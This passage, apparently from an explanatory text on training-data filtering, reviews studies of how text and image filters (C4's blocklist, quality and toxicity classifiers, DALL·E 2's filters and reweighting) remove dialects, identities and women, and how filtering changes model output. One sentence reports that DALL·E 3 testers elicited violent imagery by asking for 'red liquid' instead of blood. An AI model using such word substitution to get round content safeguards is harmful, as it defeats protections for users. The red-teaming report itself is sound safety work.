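School newspapers are one genre from one country. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, covered much more of the web by using what website owners write about themselves. They found 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl with an "about" page and, where they could, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it. They then ran ten filters over a random page from each site. Four were classifiers built like GPT-3's but with different examples of good text. The others were a small language model that scores pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, a set of rules DeepMind used for its model Gopher, and four language detectors.

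Developers set different thresholds, so the researchers looked at the pages each classifier scored in the top 10% and the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, about 10% of the pages from each occupation would fall into each group.

| Classifier's good examples | Highest shares in the top 10% | Highest shares in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
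| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Wikipedia only | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |

The texts used as examples of good writing largely determine which occupations' pages score well. Reddit users link to a lot of material about games and software, and Wikipedia covers music and science thoroughly. Lucy and colleagues conclude that filters meant to select for quality may be selecting for subject. They also found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

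Nearly every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages, although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for editing. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Also contrary to their expectations, the researchers found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

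Gopher's rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. The most common reason was that a page had too few words. Many pages in the subject areas with the highest removal rates seem to have consisted mainly of pictures, which a text filter cannot assess.

Language detectors gave low scores to sites from Asia, although the researchers had already limited the collection to pages that were probably in English. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to reject a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but got low scores because they were full of names of products, people and places. Others mixed English with another language, and a filter that keeps or removes whole pages may discard the English along with the rest.

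### C4 and Shutterstock's word list

A blocklist is much cruder than a classifier. To make C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, Google's researchers filtered Common Crawl's April 2019 archive for training a model called T5. They dropped every page that contained any word on a public blocklist, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. The photo library Shutterstock had made the list to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock called the selection subjective and gave the question behind it: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is reasonable for search suggestions but very strict for training text, because the list includes ordinary words such as "sex" as well as slurs.

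In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages are more likely to be removed simply because they contain more words. If every word has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being on the list, a page of 400 words has a 92% chance of passing the filter, while a page of 4,000 words has only a 45% chance.

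The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

They then searched for 22 kinds of identity words, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal rather than its removal rate. Words for sexual orientation, including "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in this small sample were therefore offensive or sexual, as the list intended.

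To identify dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places where people had posted them. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages the program classed as African American English, 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English, and 7.2% of the rest. It therefore kept 58% of African American English pages and 93.8% of White-aligned pages, which lowered the ratio of the first to the second by 38%. African American English made up only about 0.11% of the corpus before the list was applied and 0.07% afterward.

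*Data Caricatures*, a later study by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), casts doubt on what these figures measure. The researchers ran the same program on both versions of C4, and their counts imply a removal rate of 37%. They then had three native speakers of African American English read a sample of the pages the program had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of these pages, depending on how confident the program was, and the share was lowest where it was most confident. Many pages were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages whose vocabulary the program associates with Black Americans, many of which are not written in the dialect.

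In the same study, readers considered a smaller share of texts stereotyping or unsuitable for a model to write in C4 than in the version without the blocklist, although they seldom agreed with one another on these two points. But of the C4 texts that contained features of the dialect, the readers thought 51% were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

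Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. On web pages, 13 gave African American English lower scores than the English associated with White Americans. The program classified 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American English, compared with 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, the subset selected for educational value.

Using Wikipedia as the standard doesn't always have this effect. Two of the three exceptions among the 16 filters had Wikipedia among their good examples, though *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scoring pages with a small language model trained on Wikipedia effectively removes minority dialects. The scoring method may matter as much as the reference text, since Lucy and colleagues found that a classifier and a small language model, both trained on Wikipedia, ranked subjects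 quite differently.

### Four filters on the same sentences

Developers have many ways to remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical papers on language models and their data and counted eight strategies. A follow-up audit from June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, compared four widely used filters on the same text. The researchers took about 103,000 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl archive and picked out sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. They then ran each filter on these sentences:

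- the C4 blocklist
- Hatebase, a list of slurs
- the toxicity classifier for Dolma, an open training set
- HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit forums.

| Filter | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged | Mentions of women flagged | Mentions of men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Hatebase | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
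| Dolma classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages from only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The blocklist therefore flagged three quarters of those sentences about transgender people, not three quarters of all sentences about them, and the table cannot show which group loses more text overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of 1,000 about cisgender people. At the rates in the table, the blocklist would remove 77 sentences about transgender people and 97 about cisgender people.

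The table shows that the blocklist, which consists mainly of sexual vocabulary, flagged most of the sentences about transgender people that any of the four filters caught. The two hate-speech filters flagged few of them. The result for Central Americans is more extreme. The blocklist caught 99.3% of the flagged sentences, and Hatebase caught 0.2%. The researchers don't explain this result. A rate so close to 100% may mean that one kind of page, such as sexual advertising, supplied most of these sentences.

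Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters had flagged. One student, for example, wanted to keep a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, because it was health information. The 88.5% is not an error rate for ordinary web text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The panel was also very small, and both students came from the same research group. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after adjusting for chance (a kappa of 0.46). Their reasons sometimes conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because these treated sex workers as a commodity, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible.

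### From missing text to a changed model

These audits measure what filters do to text, but they don't show how much the lost text would have changed a model's output, because none compared models trained with and without a filter. Dodge and colleagues call poor performance on text from and about minorities "a direct consequence" of removing it, but they did not test this.

The researchers did compare C4 with a model descended from T5, using questions that forced the model to choose between two ethnic groups. The model linked "Jewish" with the favourable option 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0% of the time. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". Both gaps favour "Jewish", but the researchers say they have not shown a causal link. The comparison also covers only text that remained in C4, not what the blocklist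 removed. The blocklist had one certain, though minor, effect on T5. Google's researchers built the model's English vocabulary from the filtered text, so T5 splits "sex" into two tokens, "s" and "ex".

A prompt in African American English already shows a model which dialect to continue in, so removing other pages in that dialect from the training text should mainly make the model worse at predicting and understanding it. Consistent with this, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Language Models* that Gopher was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White-aligned English at every model size, and that the gap did not close as the models grew. Filtering may not be the cause, since the raw web also contains little of the dialect. The comparison of FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu comes closer to a controlled test, and there educational filtering made a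 model worse at predicting such tweets.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have shown bias against dialects too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes an experiment with paired tweets in which models including these two associated writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and with crime. In another experiment, native speakers of several dialects found the two models' replies more condescending and stereotyping when the prompt was in a less privileged dialect. Without access to OpenAI's filters, outsiders can't tell how much of this bias comes from filtering, the web itself or post-training.

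### Whether a corpus can do without a standard

Developers who filter their data can argue that every corpus needs some standard for what to include. Much of the raw web is boilerplate, spam, pornography or computer code, and Gao found that mild filtering improves a model. But any rule that removes this material will favour some writers over others.

Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, since nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write. They also concede that the human standards in their own tests have biases, since 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918 have gone to white authors. But they argue that needing a standard doesn't justify any particular one. They want developers to document their criteria and give their reasons, even if the reason is only that a source was available or raised test scores. They say developers should also examine what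 a filter excludes, deliberately include writers whom the usual sources neglect, and give up the idea of a general-purpose corpus. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists altogether, because whether a word offends depends on who uses it and where, and because people can easily write hateful text without the listed words.

The developers' reply is a good answer to people who demand a neutral corpus, but these researchers do not demand one. It is a weak defence of C4's blocklist, since most of the pages the list removed were outside the largely sexual groups. It is a stronger defence of classifiers, where changing the examples of good text mostly changes which writers lose out. Either kind of filter can be run on a labelled sample before training, which takes very little compute compared with the training itself.

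Keeping more text from a neglected group does not always benefit that group. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American English without involving its speakers could expose private information or teach models a caricature of the dialect. They also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that write mainstream English, which suggests that a model should understand the dialect but need not imitate it. Lucy and colleagues add that some website owners would rather not have their work in a training set.

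## DALL·E 2: removing sexual and violent images changed who appeared

When OpenAI prepared DALL·E 2, the image generator it introduced in 2022, it trained one model with a filter and another without, which the auditors of text filters did not do. OpenAI's post about the model's training data is its fullest account of a filter's side effects. DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Training still pulls an image generator towards the proportions of its data, even though the generator doesn't predict the next token.

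### Classifiers set to catch nearly everything

To remove images of graphic violence and sexual content, OpenAI wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on them. It then improved the classifiers through active learning, which means choosing the most informative additional images for people to label.

They chose these images in two ways. To reduce false alarms, they set the classifier to flag almost every violent or sexual image, along with many harmless ones, and had people label what it flagged. Most of the flagged images were harmless, so the labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures. Because this method can't find images that the classifier misses, the team also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual images they tended to miss, and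 searched the full collection for images that looked similar.

OpenAI had taken much the same approach with its previous image generator, described in *GLIDE* (2021). For the public version of that model, it removed images of people, violent images and images of two hate symbols. It tuned each classifier to miss less than 1% of the images it was meant to catch.

When filtering the training data for DALL·E 2, OpenAI again preferred losing harmless images to keeping harmful ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model something new with more data, but that making a model forget what it has learned is much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

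Such a result is normal when the target is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million images are violent or sexual, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 4% of the rest. Filtering then removes 9,900 harmful images and 39,600 harmless ones, so about 5% of the collection is lost and four fifths of the removed images are harmless.

### The same model with and without the filter

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it. But given the prompt "a ceo", it drew men almost exclusively, while the unfiltered model drew more men than women.

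OpenAI suggests two causes, which the test does not separate. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent this.

The classifiers used only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions to measure the filter's effect across the whole dataset. It counted selected words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

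These figures alone are too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. Together they lower the ratio of "woman" to "man" by 8.5%. If the unfiltered model drew men in, say, 70% of its "ceo" images, a shift of that size would raise the share to only 72%. Either the filter removed female executives far more often than women in general, or the model exaggerated the imbalance. The second is plausible because OpenAI found that guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely, amplified biases in its earlier model *GLIDE*. OpenAI published no counts for the "ceo" images, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

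The amount of data a filter removes does not reliably predict its effect. OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images to stop the model from copying its training data, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter. People who compared the results slightly preferred those from the model trained on the smaller set.

### Giving the remaining images different weights

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining images count more in training. Its post gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two thirds cats and one third dogs. Multiplying the training loss of every dog image by 2 has the same effect as showing each one twice, and restores the balance.

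Real images don't come sorted into the categories that a filter has distorted. OpenAI therefore adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, which needs no such labels. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, drawing equally from both. Let p(x) be the share of image x in the unfiltered dataset and q(x) its share in the filtered one. As in the ideal case of GPT-3's quality filter, a perfect classifier trained on equal samples gives

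P(unfiltered|x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

P(filtered|x) is q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so dividing the first by the second leaves

P(unfiltered|x) / P(filtered|x) = p(x)/q(x).

This ratio is the image's weight during training. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. An image with share q(x) and weight p(x)/q(x) contributes q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x), the same as without the filter. If the classifier were trained on twice as many unfiltered images as filtered ones, the ratio would double, and the developer would have to halve it.

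For the cats and dogs, the method gives these values:

| Images | Share before, p | Share after, q | P(unfiltered) | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/7 | 3/4 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/2 |

A dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. DALL·E 2's filter either kept an image or removed it, so every remaining image had a keep probability of 1. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule. Because the filter removed 5% of the dataset, all the remaining images became more common by the same factor, so the classifier would give each of them a weight of 0.95, and their relative frequencies wouldn't change. A weaker classifier can't identify exactly which images the filter would remove, but it can learn that images of women, for example, are rarer in the filtered set. It then gives the remaining images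 of women more weight to make up for the missing ones. OpenAI used a small version of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and trained only a linear classifier on top of it.

Weighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely. If no dogs remain, the developer has no dog images to give more weight. The proof behind the method therefore assumes that both datasets contain the same kinds of example, though in different proportions, as Choi and colleagues state. Even when some images remain, they may not be typical of those removed. Extra weight on formal portraits of women can restore the number of women in the training data but can't bring back the beach photographs that the filter mistook for sexual content.

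When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model using the weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias. OpenAI also recounted the caption words, multiplying each by the weight of its image. "Woman" was now 1% less frequent than before filtering, instead of 14% less, and "man" was 1% more frequent, instead of 6% less. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words here, evidently by mistake.) Most of the other words it checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. These word counts test the weights, not the images the model generates.

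Choi and colleagues designed their method to make a large, biased dataset resemble a small one collected to be representative. OpenAI instead used its own unfiltered data as the standard, so even a perfect repair would only restore a model that draws more men than women as chief executives. The company later addressed this bias outside the training data. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it added a technique that applies when a prompt such as "firefighter" describes a person without specifying race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

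### Less strict filters in later models

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women.

Loosening the filter made OpenAI rely more on other safeguards. An early version of DALL·E 3 could produce nudity and sexual content, and it sometimes drew suggestive images, especially of women, in response to innocent prompts. OpenAI therefore also used refusals by ChatGPT, lists of blocked words, and a classifier that checked each finished image. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female. The looser filter may not be the reason women were now over-represented, because much else had changed since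 DALL·E 2.

Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had a similar experience when it used a ready-made filter to remove adult content from the training data of version 2.0. The filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Users had to work harder to get good images of people. Within weeks, the company fine-tuned the model on less strictly filtered data and released it as version 2.1.

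### Filters for matching captions and attractive images

Filters unrelated to sex or violence can also change who appears. Many image datasets, including those behind Stable Diffusion, keep an image only if CLIP scores it as a close enough match to its caption. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million captioned web images and kept the 30% that best matched their captions, as the makers of one such dataset had done.

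They then used face-analysis software to estimate the sex and age of people in about 11,000 images that showed a single face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. The filter kept 20% to 24% of images of women in their forties, fifties and sixties, compared with 28% for men of the same ages. Among people under 20, however, it kept a larger share of the images of girls and young women than of boys and young men. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for the overall pattern, in which groups that were already rarer also lost a larger share of their images.

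The pattern did not hold everywhere. The researchers' method classed about two thirds of the faces as white, yet the filter kept a smaller share of these than of faces classed as Black or Latino. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" had some of the lowest pass rates, but so did those containing "Christian". The filter generally favoured Western websites, probably largely because CLIP had learned from English captions. The filter kept 48% of images with English captions and at most about 35% for any other common language. Among countries with enough data, images from servers in India had the highest pass rate (43%) and those from Japan the lowest (10%).

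The researchers inferred all these traits from faces, words and web addresses. They don't claim that CLIP rejected images because of who was in them. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careless captions. The filter also passed 11 of the 211 sexually explicit captions that the researchers found on adult and similar websites.

A filter for attractive images can favour women instead. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied a model that predicts how highly people would rate an image's appearance. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected using this model. Among the images it rated highest, captions mentioning women were more common than in the larger collection, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The model was trained on ratings mainly from English-speaking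 photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

Neither audit involved training new models on the filtered images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model's images follow its data. For a large set of words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the dataset's images captioned with each word to the share in images that Stable Diffusion generated from it. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation in the generated share. The rest may come from less direct associations in the data or from the model itself. This is a correlation, and Stable Diffusion had trained on a larger, related dataset, but it supports OpenAI's view that changing who appears in the training images changes who appears in the generated ones.

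### Models trained on no unsafe images

OpenAI's paired test gave no figures for how much explicit content the filter prevented. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. The original dataset had 7.94 million images made by other image generators. An automated judge classed 1.2% of them as unsafe, in categories including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. The researchers removed these images from one model's training data and repeated them in the data for others. Each model drew 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and the judge assessed the results. The last column gives the rate after fine-tuning on safe images.

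| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Output judged unsafe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 8 million | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | about 8 million | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% | 30.2% |

Filtering partly worked. It lowered the rate of unsafe images by 4 percentage points compared with the original data, and by almost 10 compared with the most contaminated set, without measurably reducing image quality. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model had a rate of about 1%, so the filter made a difference only when someone was trying to get unsafe images.

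The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The 8-million-image set with 1.2% unsafe content and the 1-million-image set with 9.6% each contain 96,000 unsafe images, yet the second produced a clearly higher rate.

It is harder to explain why a model still produced unsafe images after its training data had been filtered to remove them. The filter might have missed some, so the researchers kept only images that four different judges all considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data, but the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. The artificial training images might also have been the cause, but training on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered by the original judge, raised the rate to 23.1%.

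The part of the model that interprets the prompt explains some of the remaining unsafe images. It had been trained separately, and the researchers left it unchanged. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image-generating part can combine elements of safe images into unsafe ones. Testers of DALL·E 3 had exploited the same ability by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood.

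The version of GLIDE that OpenAI trained without images of people never drew a recognisable human in OpenAI's tests. It had seen only landscapes, animals and objects, so it had little from which to assemble a face. A model trained without violent images can still assemble a violent scene if it has seen people, knives and red paint. GLIDE's broader filter also stopped the model from drawing people for harmless purposes. The model still showed biases that don't depend on images of people. It drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and mostly church-like buildings for "a religious place".

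Some of the 16.6% may be the judge's mistakes. The four judges' rates for the same model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, although all four showed broadly similar effects of contamination. A quarter of the way through training, when the images were presumably cruder, the original judge flagged about 30% of the output from models trained on no unsafe images, roughly twice the final rate. Distorted images also triggered the judge in a later experiment. The differences between the models are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

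Later training undid part of the filter's benefit. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images, all of which the four judges considered safe. The rate of unsafe output rose for every model. Among those trained on about 8 million images, it rose most, by 8.7 percentage points, for the one trained on no unsafe images. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic images, including unsafe ones. OpenAI had set its filter strictly because adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. In this experiment, a model never trained on unsafe images produced them at a higher rate after fine-tuning (25.3%) than the model trained on unfiltered data did before fine-tuning (20.6%).

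## Twenty-eight models trained on differently filtered text

OpenAI and Friedrich's team tested image filters by training models that differed only in their data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues did the same for text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying only the age, filtering or sources of the training text. They trained some models on C4, without its usual blocklist, and others on the Pile. Every model trained for the same number of steps, covering about 185 billion tokens, so removing text did not shorten the training.

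The researchers fine-tuned each model on the same examples before testing how well it answered questions and recognized toxic text, so any systematic difference between the models had to come from pretraining. They measured toxic output without fine-tuning.

### Two scores and their thresholds

The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw built for moderating online comments. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that readers would find a text rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. A text scoring 0.9 is more likely to be seen this way than one scoring 0.6, but it isn't necessarily nastier. A Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the service to assess their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots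 nicer* (2023).

Longpre and colleagues removed every document that scored above a threshold, and trained a separate model for each threshold from 0.95 down to 0.3. To score quality, they used the classifier used for Google's language models PaLM and GLaM, which compares a page's words with those of Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It scores pages from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality), so a lower threshold again removes more text. They also tried two inverse filters, one that removed the least toxic text and one that removed the highest-quality text.

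### Less toxic output, weaker recognition of toxicity

The table gives the results for toxicity filters on C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4. Recognition is an average over four tests of spotting hateful or offensive text. Toxic output combines three measures of how often a model's continuations scored at least 0.5 on Perspective.

| Text removed | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
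|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.7% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Given a harmless opening, the model trained on the most strictly filtered text was roughly half as likely as the unfiltered model to write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts (19.8% versus 41.8%). With toxic openings, the rate fell by only about a third, from 84.6% to 55.0%.

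The same filter made the model worse at recognising abuse, mainly on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its hardest part, the chance that the model would rank a random hateful text above a random harmless one fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. On the two other collections, the score fell by less than two points. The model trained on the inverse filter's text recognised abuse best on all four tests, although it also produced the most toxic output. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend an inverse filter to anyone building a model for content moderation.

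C4's original blocklist removed 21% of the text, weakened recognition by 1.8% and reduced toxic output by 25.6%. The Perspective filter with a threshold of 0.5 weakened recognition by the same amount but reduced toxic output by 35.0%. This comparison is biased towards Perspective, however, because Perspective also graded the output.

### Why question answering suffered

It is unclear why removing toxic text made the models worse at answering questions that mostly had nothing to do with abuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may have done worse because they had less text to learn from, but they did not train a model on an equally small random sample to test this. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such a control on a very small corpus, in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly harmed performance and clearly reduced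 bias. Performance fell equally when the same number of harmless sentences were removed instead, but bias didn't fall as much.

The amount of text removed can't fully explain the C4 results, though. A toxicity filter that removed 14% of the text lowered question-answering performance by 1.2%, while a quality filter that removed 16% raised it by 1.0%, so what a filter removes evidently matters too.

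Another possible explanation is that the tests contain toxic text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, found blocklisted words in 2.3% of the examples in a standard language test. They then removed such examples from two tests and compared a model trained on unfiltered text with one trained on blocklist-filtered text. In one of the tests, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model had scored 49.0% and the filtered one 46.2%. Removing the examples changed the scores to 48.9% and 46.2%, so toxic test questions explain almost none of the gap.

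### Why quality filtering made output more toxic

A light quality filter was the best choice for question answering, yet every quality filter also increased toxic output.

| Text removed | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.5 (inverse) | 73% | −3.1% | −0.9% | +9.7% |
| Scores above 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | −0.1% | +7.3% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 84% | +1.0% | +1.1% | +10.4% |
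| Scores above 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | +1.8% | +9.6% |

Toxicity and quality scores measure different things. In both C4 and the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had higher average quality scores than documents with low ones. Books are the clearest example. Their well-edited sentences score high on quality, but novels also contain swearing, violence and sex. A filter that favours pages resembling books can raise the share of such material while it removes advertisements and lists of keywords, which are rarely offensive.

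This explanation doesn't cover the inverse filter, which removed the highest-quality pages and still increased toxic output by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single scale of quality is too simple to predict what a model will write. Noise may also be part of the explanation. The results for a model trained on unfiltered C4 appear in two lists, one for each set of filters, and they differ. For openings about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of the continuations were toxic in one list and 3.4% in the other. Measured against the first list, the quality filters still increased toxic output, but by only 3% to 6%, and the inverse filter by about 4%. Effects this small need repeated training runs to confirm. The strict toxicity filters' effect is far too large for such noise to explain.

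The benefit of quality filtering was also uneven. The lightest filter raised scores on biomedical and academic questions by more than 6%, although the classifier rates academic writing low. The same filter lowered the score on questions about books by 2.2%, and the strictest filter lowered it by 6.7%, although the classifier was trained on books. The books result is less certain because that category contains only one set of questions.

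### Removing one source at a time

The Pile is divided into labelled parts, so the researchers could leave out one kind of source and train on the rest. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on the whole collection.

| Source left out | Share of the data | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
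| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Court opinions and patents | 9% | −0.6% | −0.4% | +0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Chat logs, emails and subtitles | 1% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

Books and Reddit-linked pages contributed most to toxic output relative to their size, but they also helped considerably with question answering and recognition. A developer who drops them to reduce toxic output gets a model that is somewhat worse at both tasks.

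Varied text often helped more than specialised text. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl but rose by 2.2% without the academic papers, probably because ordinary web pages and books explain much of the same material at the level the questions require. Biomedical papers were an exception, as scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8% without them. Code appears to help very little in this table, but none of the questions required programming.

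### The date of the text

Choosing when to crawl is also a way of filtering. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model on each. They then tested the models on five tasks with dated examples, such as identifying which newspaper published an article or a Twitter user's political affiliation.

Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test, compared with 2.8 points for each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the drop due to pretraining text. For instance, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on newspaper articles from 2010 and tested them on others from that year. The model with web text up to 2013 identified 93.7% of the newspapers, and the one with text up to 2022 identified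 90.5%.

Models scored lower when the test was older or newer than their training text, and the loss was larger when the test was newer. This complicates comparisons between generations of models. A test written years ago slightly favors models trained on text from the same period, and a new test makes old models look worse than they did when they were current.

### Text about and by minorities

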